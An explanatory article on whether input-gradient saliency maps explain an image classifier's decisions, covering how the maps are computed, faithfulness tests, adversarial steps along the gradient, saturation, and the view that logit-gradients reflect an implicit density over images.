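# Do input-gradient saliency maps explain an image classifier's decision?

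## What an input-gradient map is and what it is assumed to show

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". Most are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Hardly any of the weights means something on its own, so people who rely on a classifier often want an explanation of its labels. A saliency map is one of the oldest such explanations for deep networks, and one of those that need the least computation. It is an image of the same size as the input, in which the brightness of each pixel is the absolute value of a derivative, the rate at which one of the network's outputs changes as that input pixel changes. The vector of all these derivatives is the input-gradient.

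Readers commonly assume the classifier based its decision on the bright pixels. Researchers disagree about whether the gradient supports that reading. Much of the disagreement stems from details of how a network computes a label from pixels, and which value in that computation one differentiates.

### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). This list, written $x$, has 150,528 numbers for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size. The network turns $x$ into $C$ scores, one for each class, through a sequence of layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative result with zero. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layers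 combine the remaining values into the $C$ scores. The score for class $i$, written $f_i(x)$, is the logit of that class and can be any real number.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp f_j(x)}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1, for instance, become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. These are the network's probabilities for the labels given the image, and together they form the conditional label distribution, $p(y|x)$. The classifier's decision is the label with the highest probability, which is also the label with the largest logit because softmax preserves the order of the logits.

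Training also uses the probabilities. It adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, usually the cross-entropy $\ell_i(x)=-\log p(y=i\mid x)$, where $i$ is the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the top-scoring class is correct and 2.17 if the runner-up is. The loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it constrains the differences between logits but not any single logit by itself.

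### Computing the gradient and drawing the map

The standard recipe comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who worked with a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They began with a classifier simple enough to read directly, one whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $w^{T}x+b$. There the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance for the class. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

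$$f_i(x)\approx f_i(x_0)+w^{T}(x-x_0),\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Simonyan and colleagues proposed reading this $w$ like the weights of the simple classifier. Its large entries mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and the researchers expected these pixels to lie on the object.

Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in $w$ in a single backward pass, whereas estimating them by nudging each of the 150,528 input values would mean rerunning the network for each one. It starts at the chosen logit and applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the pixels. At a convolutional layer, it convolves the incoming gradient with the same filter, flipped. At a ReLU, it passes the gradient where the unit's input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. At a max-pooling layer, it sends the whole gradient to the position that held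 the largest value. Training uses the same algorithm to differentiate the loss with respect to the weights, while a saliency map keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the logit with respect to the pixels.

Suppose a network with two input pixels computes the logit $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)+x_2$. For the image $(0.5,\,0.2)$, the ReLU's input is positive, so the derivative is $3\times2=6$ for $x_1$ and $-3+1=-2$ for $x_2$. For the image $(0.1,\,0.6)$, the ReLU's input is negative, so the derivatives are 0 and 1. The network is the same, but $x_1$ is the brighter pixel in the first map and $x_2$ is the brighter pixel in the second, so a saliency map is specific to one image and one class.

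To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and then, for each pixel, the largest of the three colour values. A pixel with derivatives 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets a brightness of 0.05. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that discarding the sign in this way gave clearer maps for photographs, possibly because the sign depends on context. A dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can give derivatives of opposite sign. For handwritten digits, which are always white, they thought the sign worth keeping. They also capped the most extreme values, at about the 99th percentile, because a few outlying pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. Two published maps may therefore differ because of how they were drawn.

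Most saliency maps show the gradient of a logit, or logit-gradient. One can also differentiate $\log p(y=i\mid x)$, which gives the log-probability gradient; the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is its negative. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score for a companion technique, which searches for an image that maximises the score of a class. The probability of a class can rise because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted the search to concentrate on the class in question. But the classifier's decision depends on how the scores compare, which is a reason to use the log-probability gradient when explaining that decision.

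Several better-known methods build on the same gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), sums it along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the image itself, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient there into one weight per filter, and uses the weights to combine the filters' responses into a coarse heat-map.

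### How people read the map

Current teaching still includes the plain gradient and the usual reading of it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook, describes a pixel with a large gradient, in one sentence, both as one where a small change would most change the prediction and as one the network is "looking at". The book is a language model's distillation of online course notes, so it is probably a fair sample of what teaching material repeats. Birchfield also tested the saliency map by planting a white square in one corner of every training photograph of a car and training a classifier that came to depend on the square. On test images with the square, the map peaked inside it 96 per cent of the time. Birchfield still advises some scepticism about what else in an image might attract the gradient.

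Surveys use similar language. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes saliency maps as highlighting the pixels relevant to a prediction. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), whose *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* covers more than 100 studies of digitised tissue slides, describe gradient methods as identifying the pixels that most influence a prediction. But a few lines later they call the gradient signal correlational rather than causal, and they consider saliency maps generally insufficient on their own for clinical reporting.

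### Three claims in one

The statement that the map explains the decision combines three claims that differ greatly in how well they are supported. The determination claim is that $p(y|x)$ fixes the gradient, so two networks with the same class probabilities for every image would yield the same maps. The sensitivity claim is that the gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in the pixels. The relevance assumption is that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction.

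Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) write in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the use of input-gradients is commonly justified by a looser form of the determination claim, that these gradients carry information about $p(y|x)$. If the determination claim is false, a map can change while every probability, and so every decision, stays the same. Whether it is true depends on which output is differentiated. A derivative depends only on the function being differentiated, so $p(y|x)$ determines the log-probability gradient. It does not determine the logit-gradient, because adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues cite as an advantage of gradients that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs have equal gradients, even if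 their internals differ. This is correct, but it does not cover networks with equal probabilities and unequal logits.

The sensitivity claim is true by definition for infinitely small changes, but not necessarily for changes of any actual size. Smilkov and colleagues altered a photograph in small steps towards a copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. The gradient at the original photograph therefore held only for changes too small for a person to see, at least for that pixel.

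The relevance assumption is the strongest. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) call it assumption (A) in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* and point out that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients rest on adapted versions of it. Smilkov and colleagues defined the gradient as the effect of a tiny change and wrote only that "one might hope" for the map to highlight key regions. That hope needs an argument, because sensitivity is not the same as relevance. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that blaming something for a result involves comparing the result with what would have happened without it. Crediting a pixel with part of a result requires the same comparison, but the gradient compares the image only with nearly identical images.

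An example of theirs, slightly extended, shows how the claims come apart. The function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. Add a second pixel with a very small effect and let the logit be

$$f(x_1,x_2)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1)+0.01\,x_2$$

For the image $(2,\,1)$, the logit is 1.01, and $x_1$ contributes 1 of it relative to a black image. The gradient is $(0,\,0.01)$. This correctly describes sensitivity, since a small change to $x_1$ leaves the logit unchanged, but it ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$, which reverses the order of their contributions. For the image $(0.99,\,1)$, the gradient is $(1,\,0.01)$, and its ranking matches the contributions, which are 0.99 and 0.01. But the gradient implies that raising $x_1$ by 0.1 will add 0.1 to the logit, and it adds only 0.01. The relevance assumption therefore holds for this image, while the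 sensitivity claim fails for a step of modest size.

Proving that $p(y|x)$ does or does not determine a gradient does not show whether the gradient's large entries fall on the pixels that matter. Suppose the classifier has one other class, whose logit is always zero. For either image, $p(y|x)$ determines the log-probability gradient but not the logit gradient. Yet the two gradients rank the pixels identically, so their large entries fall on the same pixels.

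As the flat stretch in this example shows, a feature can change the prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of attribution methods, lists this among the standard failures of raw saliency. To find out how often it happens in trained networks, researchers have deleted pixels and planted informative ones in known places.

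### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Looking at an input-gradient map does not show whether it explains the classifier's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. They wrote about language models, but the distinction also applies to images, where a faithful map reflects what the classifier computes, whether or not it looks sensible.

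A map can be faithful without looking plausible, or the reverse. Raw gradient maps look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the background, and Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the specks might mark pixels that really are central to the network's decision. In that case, a cleaner map would be less faithful. They nevertheless compared methods by eye on 200 random images, because there was no known right answer to check against, and looked for highlights on the object rather than the background. This test rewards plausibility, so if a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map that highlighted the water and left the boat dark would be judged worse.

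For the opposite case, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a rigged heat-map that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions with the system, even though the maps show nothing about how it works. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg say that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness.

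The same caution applies to the early evidence for saliency maps. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in an international competition. They took the brightest 5 per cent of pixels as a sample of the object and the dimmest 30 per cent as a sample of the background, then used a colour-based segmentation program to label the rest. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, although their network had never been given object locations. The gradient therefore carries information about where the object is, but this supports the relevance assumption only if the classifier relies on the object and not on its surroundings.

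Tests of faithfulness need some other reference, and every candidate has its own assumptions. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the score changed, and compared those changes with their heat-maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a modified gradient. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. However, both correlations are low, and covering a patch changes the image much more than the small changes a gradient describes.

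Under another common test, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this assumes such models reason in the same way. Anyone who rejects the assumption can reply that two networks may reach identical probabilities through different computations, and that different maps may be faithful to each. This reply matters for the determination claim, because that claim's failure counts against saliency maps only to the extent that "the decision" means the probabilities and not the computation behind them.

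Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will pass every such test, and prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs. Six years later, there is still no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across models and tasks.

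## The view that input-gradients show what the classifier responds to

The case for input-gradients starts from calculus. If a function $f$ is differentiable at an image $x$, then for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)+\nabla f(x)^{T}\delta+r(\delta)$$

where the remainder $r(\delta)$ shrinks faster than $\delta$ does. No other vector can replace $\nabla f(x)$ in this equation, so any rival linear account of how the output behaves near $x$ is wrong for small enough changes.

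For a linear model, the remainder is zero everywhere and the gradient equals the weights. A ReLU network comes close because it consists of linear pieces. The network is a weighted sum of the image's pixels until a change to the image switches a ReLU on or off or alters which value a max-pooling layer selects. The earlier two-pixel example, $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)+x_2$, equals $6x_1-2x_2$ wherever $x_2<2x_1$, so its gradient of $(6,-2)$ is exact for every image in that region. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, who criticize attribution methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), exempt linear models and infinitesimally small changes from their negative conclusions.

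All this supports the claim that input-gradients show which pixels a classifier responds to. To conclude that they also explain its decisions, one needs evidence that the classifier uses those pixels to decide.

### Probabilities or scores

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient as a general way to explain single predictions. Most tools of the time ranked features by their usefulness across a whole dataset. For a classifier with two classes, where $p(x)$ is the probability of the positive class, they defined the explanation vector of an input $x_0$ as

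$$\eta(x_0)=\nabla p(x)\big|_{x=x_0}$$

The sign of an entry shows whether increasing that feature raises or lowers the probability, and the entry's size shows by how much. For classifiers that produce labels without probabilities, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth probability model to the labels and differentiated that model instead. Two classifiers that agree on all the labels then receive identical explanations, so this version of the method has a form of the determination claim built into it.

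Their largest test used a probabilistic classifier that had learned from 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations, based on counts of 142 molecular substructures. The researchers computed the gradient for each of 4,512 further compounds and ranked the substructures by their average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The five known to counteract harm had a mean rank of 138, almost at the bottom. Nobody had given the classifier this knowledge, so the gradients must have reflected something it had learned from the data. They also matched a known exception. Toxicologists had already established that steroids are immune to the effect of one harmful substructure, the epoxide, and its gradients were just below zero in nearly all the steroids that contained it.

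This is good evidence, but for an easier case than photographs, because a count of epoxides means something by itself, unlike a single pixel. In an experiment on images, Baehrens and colleagues moved handwritten twos and eights in steps along their explanation vectors. Many twos gained the missing strokes of an eight, but the eights often failed to turn into twos, and the results were weaker on digits outside the training set.

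Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit instead of the probability. They chose the logit when searching for an image that typifies a class, because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' scores, and they found that using the probability gave less distinct images. They did not argue separately for using the logit in saliency maps. The 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey still treats the logit as the function to explain when there are several classes.

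The chain rule shows what separates the two quantities:

$$\nabla p_i=p_i\Big(\nabla f_i-\sum_{j}p_j\nabla f_j\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ means $p(y=i\mid x)$. The probability gradient subtracts an average of all the classes' logit-gradients, so it is zero at a pixel that raises every logit equally. It also shrinks when the classifier is confident. With two classes it equals $p_1(1-p_1)(\nabla f_1-\nabla f_2)$, and the factor $p_1(1-p_1)$ is about 0.001 when $p_1=0.999$. The logit-gradient does not shrink in this way, but it does not account for the competing classes.

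### Small steps along the gradient flip the label

If the gradient had no bearing on decisions, moving an image a short way along it would rarely change the label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that it usually does. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell_i(x)\big)$$

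where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label $i$. Every input value moves by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss. To first order, no other change that keeps each value within $\varepsilon$ of the original lowers the probability of the correct label more.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of 0.25 made a small deep network mislabel 89.4 per cent of images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in the wrong labels. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a step of 0.1 on rescaled pixels gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15 per cent. For GoogLeNet, a larger network that classifies photographs, a step of 0.007 was enough to change the label in one example. That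 is about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

Such small steps work because their effects add up over many pixels. Suppose a linear score has 150,528 weights, each 0.01 in size. Moving every input value by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by about 10.5. If the signs of the moves are random instead, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is about 0.027, roughly 388 times smaller. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a similar result for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is only slightly curved. Noise in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest step that changes the label, where $d$ is the number of input values. Few directions therefore change the label easily, and the gradient identifies them.

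The attack is an incomplete test of saliency maps, however, because it uses only the sign of each derivative, while the usual map shows only the size. The high error rates show that the signs are jointly right often enough to change the decision, but not that a bright pixel matters more than a dim one. The attack also uses the loss gradient, which $p(y|x)$ determines, while most maps show the logit-gradient, which $p(y|x)$ does not determine.

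An attack can succeed in changing the label even when the Taylor approximation at the original image is a poor estimate of how the output changes along the way. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the attacks to networks being nearly linear. To check this, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to find every point at which a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to the next along a straight line. They applied it to the line between a test image and its gradient-sign counterpart, using networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The line crossed many pieces, and on average the gradient along it differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 per cent.

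### Penalising gradients changes what a network uses

A more direct experiment alters the gradients and looks at what happens to the decisions. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a person mark the regions of each training image that ought not to matter. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log p(y=k\mid x_n)\Big)^{2}$$

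Here $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person marked input value $d$ of image $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training now has to produce a network that labels the images correctly and has small log-probability gradients in the marked regions.

In one test the images were 5 by 5 pixels, and either of two rules was enough to label them. In one class the four corners all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class neither was true. Ordinary training always produced a network with large gradients at the corners. When the researchers penalised large gradients there, they moved to the top row and the network learned the other rule. Penalising them in both places reduced accuracy to chance, as expected if there was no third rule for the network to learn.

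In their second image test, each image of a digit had a decoy, a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network scored 55 per cent on the test images, against 96 per cent for the same design on ordinary MNIST, so it had come to depend on the square. Penalising the gradients inside the squares restored accuracy to the ordinary MNIST level.

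The recovery matters because it measures the network's reliance on the square without using gradients. In principle, a network could satisfy the penalty and still rely on the square if its output changed with the shade in flat steps, leaving a gradient of zero at every training image. The random shades would then still have caused errors. The experiment shows that the log-probability gradient can be tied closely enough to what a network uses that people can change what it uses by penalizing the gradient. It does not show that the same holds in a large network with many overlapping cues, because the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and the decoys were in known places.

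### Averaged gradients recover learned features

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, went further and proposed that networks learn features by giving more weight to inputs with large gradients. They worked with fully connected networks, in which every unit of the first layer has its own weight for every input value. For a network with a single output $f$ and $n$ training images, the average gradient outer product is the matrix

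$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_p)\,\nabla f(x_p)^{T}$$

The $k$-th diagonal entry of $G$ is the average of $(\partial f/\partial x_k)^2$, so the diagonal is, in effect, the average of the squared saliency maps. The researchers compared $G$ with $W_1^{T}W_1$, where $W_1$ holds the first layer's weights. The diagonal of $W_1^{T}W_1$ shows how heavily the first layer weights each input value. On four tasks with photographs of celebrities' faces, such as recognising a smile or a necktie, the two matrices had correlations between 0.970 and 0.998. Across 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85 for the networks' layers.

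Part of this agreement follows from the chain rule. The gradient at the pixels is $W_1^{T}$ times the gradient at the first layer's units, so its pattern reflects the weights. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the two matrices match for any first layer when the later layers are random and very wide. A high correlation alone therefore does not show that the decision depends on the pixels with large gradients.

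In one experiment, a network learned to tell from a face whether the person was wearing lipstick, and was right on 90.79 per cent of test images. The averaged gradients were largest around the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test image with those of one individual, accuracy fell by only 3.66 per cent. When they did the same with the eyes, it fell by 27.22 per cent, to slightly above chance. The network therefore relied more on the eyes than on the lips, as the gradients had indicated, and it would have been a mistake to reject the gradients because they didn't look sensible.

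Because squared derivatives cannot cancel when averaged, a pixel with an average near zero must have a small derivative in almost every training image. But a pixel that is bright on average may be dark in a particular map, and the average cannot show whether it should be dark there. The networks in the image tests with misleading cues were trained with squared error, which pushes each output towards a fixed target of 0 or 1. Cross-entropy constrains only the differences between logits, so the result of those tests does not automatically apply to the logit-gradients of ordinary classifiers.

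### A noisy map may be a faithful one

Defenders can reply to the complaint that raw gradient maps are mostly noise with a possibility that Smilkov and colleagues allowed for, that the specks mark pixels the network really uses. The clearest example is a linear model, whose gradient is the whole classifier apart from a constant. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens, and it made errors on 1.6 per cent of the images. People could not readily recognise anything to do with threes and sevens in the pattern formed by the signs of its weights, yet a step of 0.25 along that pattern raised the error rate to 99 per cent.

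Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found evidence that deep networks use such patterns too. They call a feature, meaning any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, useful if it correlates with the correct label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

A useful feature is robust if its correlation with the correct label stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to each image. Otherwise, it is non-robust. Ordinary training does not favor robust features, since both kinds reduce the loss.

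To find out whether non-robust features are enough for classification, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. They changed the pixels of each photograph slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

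With randomly chosen targets, the new network correctly classified 63.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images and 87.9 per cent of those in Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. Training on the original images gave 95.3 and 96.6 per cent. The small changes might also have strengthened some visible features of the target class, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this leakage accounts for a little of the accuracy. They also gave every class one fixed target, so that, for example, all dogs were labelled as cats. A network that learned the visible features would then do worse on ordinary photographs, because those features were paired with the wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on Restricted ImageNet.

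This is relevant to saliency maps because such small changes are usually made by following the input-gradient of the loss towards the target class. The new network learned to classify real photographs from what those gradients had added, which it could not have done if they were noise. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as networks rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

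Ilyas and colleagues did not examine saliency maps, and their result concerns changes accumulated over whole images and a whole training set. It leaves open whether a given speck in a map marks a useful pattern, and some specks probably do not. They cite adversarial examples, built by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a new network cannot learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots of one set of weights. A gradient that reflects a blind spot is still faithful, since the network does respond that way, but it is not evidence of a pattern in the data.

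The reply that the network may respond to something we cannot see removes an objection, but it doesn't prove that any particular map is right, because it applies equally to a random picture. The defence therefore has to rest on tests that don't depend on appearance, such as randomising the network's weights to see whether the map changes.

### Locality and saturation

Those who hold this view accept that the gradient describes the classifier's behavior only in a small region around an image. The size of that region depends on the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces of three convolutional networks along the straight line from a black image to each CIFAR-10 test image. On average, the line passed through about 2,600 pieces in the smallest network and about 14,100 in the largest. The gradient at the test image is exact for the last piece but may not hold for the others. A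 change such as removing an object from the image is usually large enough to cross many pieces.

The other accepted limit is saturation, the name for flat stretches like the one in the earlier example $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1)$. It can hide even a feature that decides the label by itself. Take a classifier with a single input $x$ and two classes. One logit is always zero, and the other is

$$f(x)=10\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)\big]-5$$

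This logit is $-5$ when $x$ is 0 or less, rises linearly as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 5 when $x$ is greater than 1. The probability of its class rises from 0.007 to 0.993. But at $x=2$ the derivative is $10\times(1-1)=0$, so the gradient for $x$ is zero even though $x$ is the only feature that affects the logit.

Differentiating the probability or its logarithm instead of the logit does not help here, because both are also flat at $x=2$, where the network itself has levelled off. Softmax can also make the gradient small, but this problem is milder because differentiating the logit avoids it. For example, if the logit were $x$, the probability gradient at $x=10$ would be about 0.000045, while the logit gradient would be 1.

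Baehrens and colleagues described a related case in their original paper. One class forms a cluster between two clusters of the other class, all in a horizontal row, so only the horizontal coordinate matters. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero. They suggested using second derivatives, which identify the horizontal coordinate as important but don't give a direction along it. This also fails where the probability is completely flat, so they proposed a smoother approximation of the classifier that reflects its behaviour further away. Second derivatives don't help with the logits of a ReLU network, because they are zero inside every linear piece.

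Ross and colleagues took saturation into account when they designed their penalty. They chose to require small gradients in regions that ought not to matter, rather than large gradients in regions that ought to, because even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the image is far from the decision boundary. The same asymmetry applies to reading a map. The output responds to a bright pixel at that image, but a dark pixel may be one the classifier ignores or one whose effect is already complete.

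## The view that logit-gradients describe a density over images, not the decision

The classifier's decision depends only on the differences between logits, yet most saliency maps show the gradient of a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore argue that a logit-gradient need not carry any information about the decision. They attribute the recognisable shapes in saliency maps to a model of what images of each class look like, which is implicit in the logits of every softmax classifier.

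### Changing the map without changing any probability

A function $g(x)$ that assigns a number to each image cancels out of the softmax when one adds it to every logit:

$$\frac{\exp(f_i(x)+g(x))}{\sum_j\exp(f_j(x)+g(x))}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\exp f_i(x)}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j\exp f_j(x)}=p(y=i\mid x)$$

This property of softmax goes by the name of shift-invariance. The logit-gradients, however, do change:

$$\nabla\big(f_i(x)+g(x)\big)=\nabla f_i(x)+\nabla g(x)$$

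Because $g$ may depend on the image, $\nabla g$ can be any pattern. The maps stay the same only if $g$ is constant, which makes its gradient zero. Setting $g(x)=u^{T}x$, for instance, adds the pattern $u$ to the logit-gradient of every class at every image. Only the difference between two classes' gradients stays the same, because both change by the same amount. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

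Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, a well-known image classifier. They added the same quantity to every logit, and this quantity depended only on the network's activity in the top left corner of the image. The probabilities did not change, but Grad-CAM heat-maps computed from the logits highlighted the top left corner, whether the class being explained was soccer ball, maze or dog. Heat-maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

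### Splitting the logit-gradient

Let $Z(x)=\sum_j\exp f_j(x)$ be the sum of the exponentiated logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives $\log p(y=i\mid x)=f_i(x)-\log Z(x)$. Rearranging and differentiating gives

$$\nabla f_i(x)=\nabla\log p(y=i\mid x)+\nabla\log Z(x)$$

The gradient of $\log Z$ is the same for every class, and it is the weighted average of logit-gradients that appears in the formula for the probability gradient. Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to both the logit-gradient and the gradient of $\log Z$, so their difference, the log-probability gradient, does not change.

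Consider an image with three pixels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a classifier whose three logits are

$$A=2a+c,\qquad B=b+c,\qquad C=c$$

At $a=1$, $b=1$ and $c=0$, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, so the classifier assigns probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and chooses A. The gradients for class A are as follows.

| Quantity differentiated | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
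| Log-probability of A | 0.67 | −0.24 | 0 |
| $\log Z$ | 1.33 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Logit of A after adding $10c$ to all logits | 2 | 0 | 11 |

Pixel $c$ raises all three logits equally and so cannot affect the label, but in the ordinary saliency map it is half as bright as $a$. Pixel $b$ is completely dark, although it matters because raising it favours the runner-up. Adding $10c$ to all three logits makes $c$ the brightest pixel, with $a$ only 18 per cent as bright, but leaves the probabilities at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

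Like the probability gradient, the log-probability gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. Writing it as

$$\nabla\log p(y=i\mid x)=\sum_{j\neq i}p_j\,(\nabla f_i-\nabla f_j)$$

shows why. The weights $p_j$ of the competing classes add up to $1-p_i$, so as $p_i$ approaches 1 the whole sum approaches zero, provided that the logit-gradients stay bounded. Raising $a$ from 1 to 5 in the example makes the probability of A 0.9998. The log-probability gradient shrinks to about $(0.0003,\,-0.0001,\,0)$, while the logit-gradient is still $(2,0,1)$. For an image that the classifier labels with high confidence, a logit map is therefore almost entirely a map of $\nabla\log Z$.

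It would be a mistake to infer that such a map has nothing to do with the decision. Averaging the relation $\log Z=f_j-\log p_j$ over all $C$ classes gives

$$\log Z(x)=\bar f(x)-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j}\log p(y=j\mid x)$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean of the logits. The class probabilities determine everything on the right except $\bar f$, so the arbitrary part of a logit-gradient is the gradient of the mean logit and nothing more. In the example, this is $(0.67,\,0.33,\,1)$. Subtracting it from $(2,0,1)$ leaves $(1.33,\,-0.33,\,0)$, which no shift can alter and which does not fade as confidence grows. How far an ordinary map can mislead about the decision thus depends on how large the gradient of the mean logit is in a trained network, and the shift argument alone does not answer that.

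### Reading the logits as a density

If logit-gradients can take any form, it is puzzling that in practice they so often outline the object. Srinivas and Fleuret look for the explanation in energy-based models, which turn an arbitrary function into a probability density by exponentiating it and dividing by a constant. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, had applied this idea to the logits of a classifier, defining a joint density over images and labels:

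$$p_\theta(x,\,y=i)=\frac{\exp f_i(x)}{K},\qquad K=\int\sum_j\exp f_j(x)\,dx$$

The constant $K$ involves every possible image, so nobody can compute it, but most uses don't require its value. Summing the joint density over the classes gives a density over images alone, $p_\theta(x)=Z(x)/K$. Dividing the joint density by $p_\theta(x)$ cancels $K$ and gives the usual softmax probabilities. An existing classifier therefore fits this definition without changing its weights.

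The same definition gives a density over images for each class, $p_\theta(x\mid y=i)$, which is proportional to $\exp f_i(x)$. Srinivas and Fleuret call it the implicit density model. Neither $K$ nor the frequency of the class depends on the image, so both disappear on differentiation:

$$\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x\mid y=i)=\nabla_x f_i(x)$$

On this view, the logit-gradient for "gazelle" points in the direction that makes the image more typical of gazelle images. A pixel is bright if a small change to it would make the image much more or much less typical, whether or not that change helps to tell gazelles from other animals. Grass might well be bright in the map even if the images in every class showed grass.

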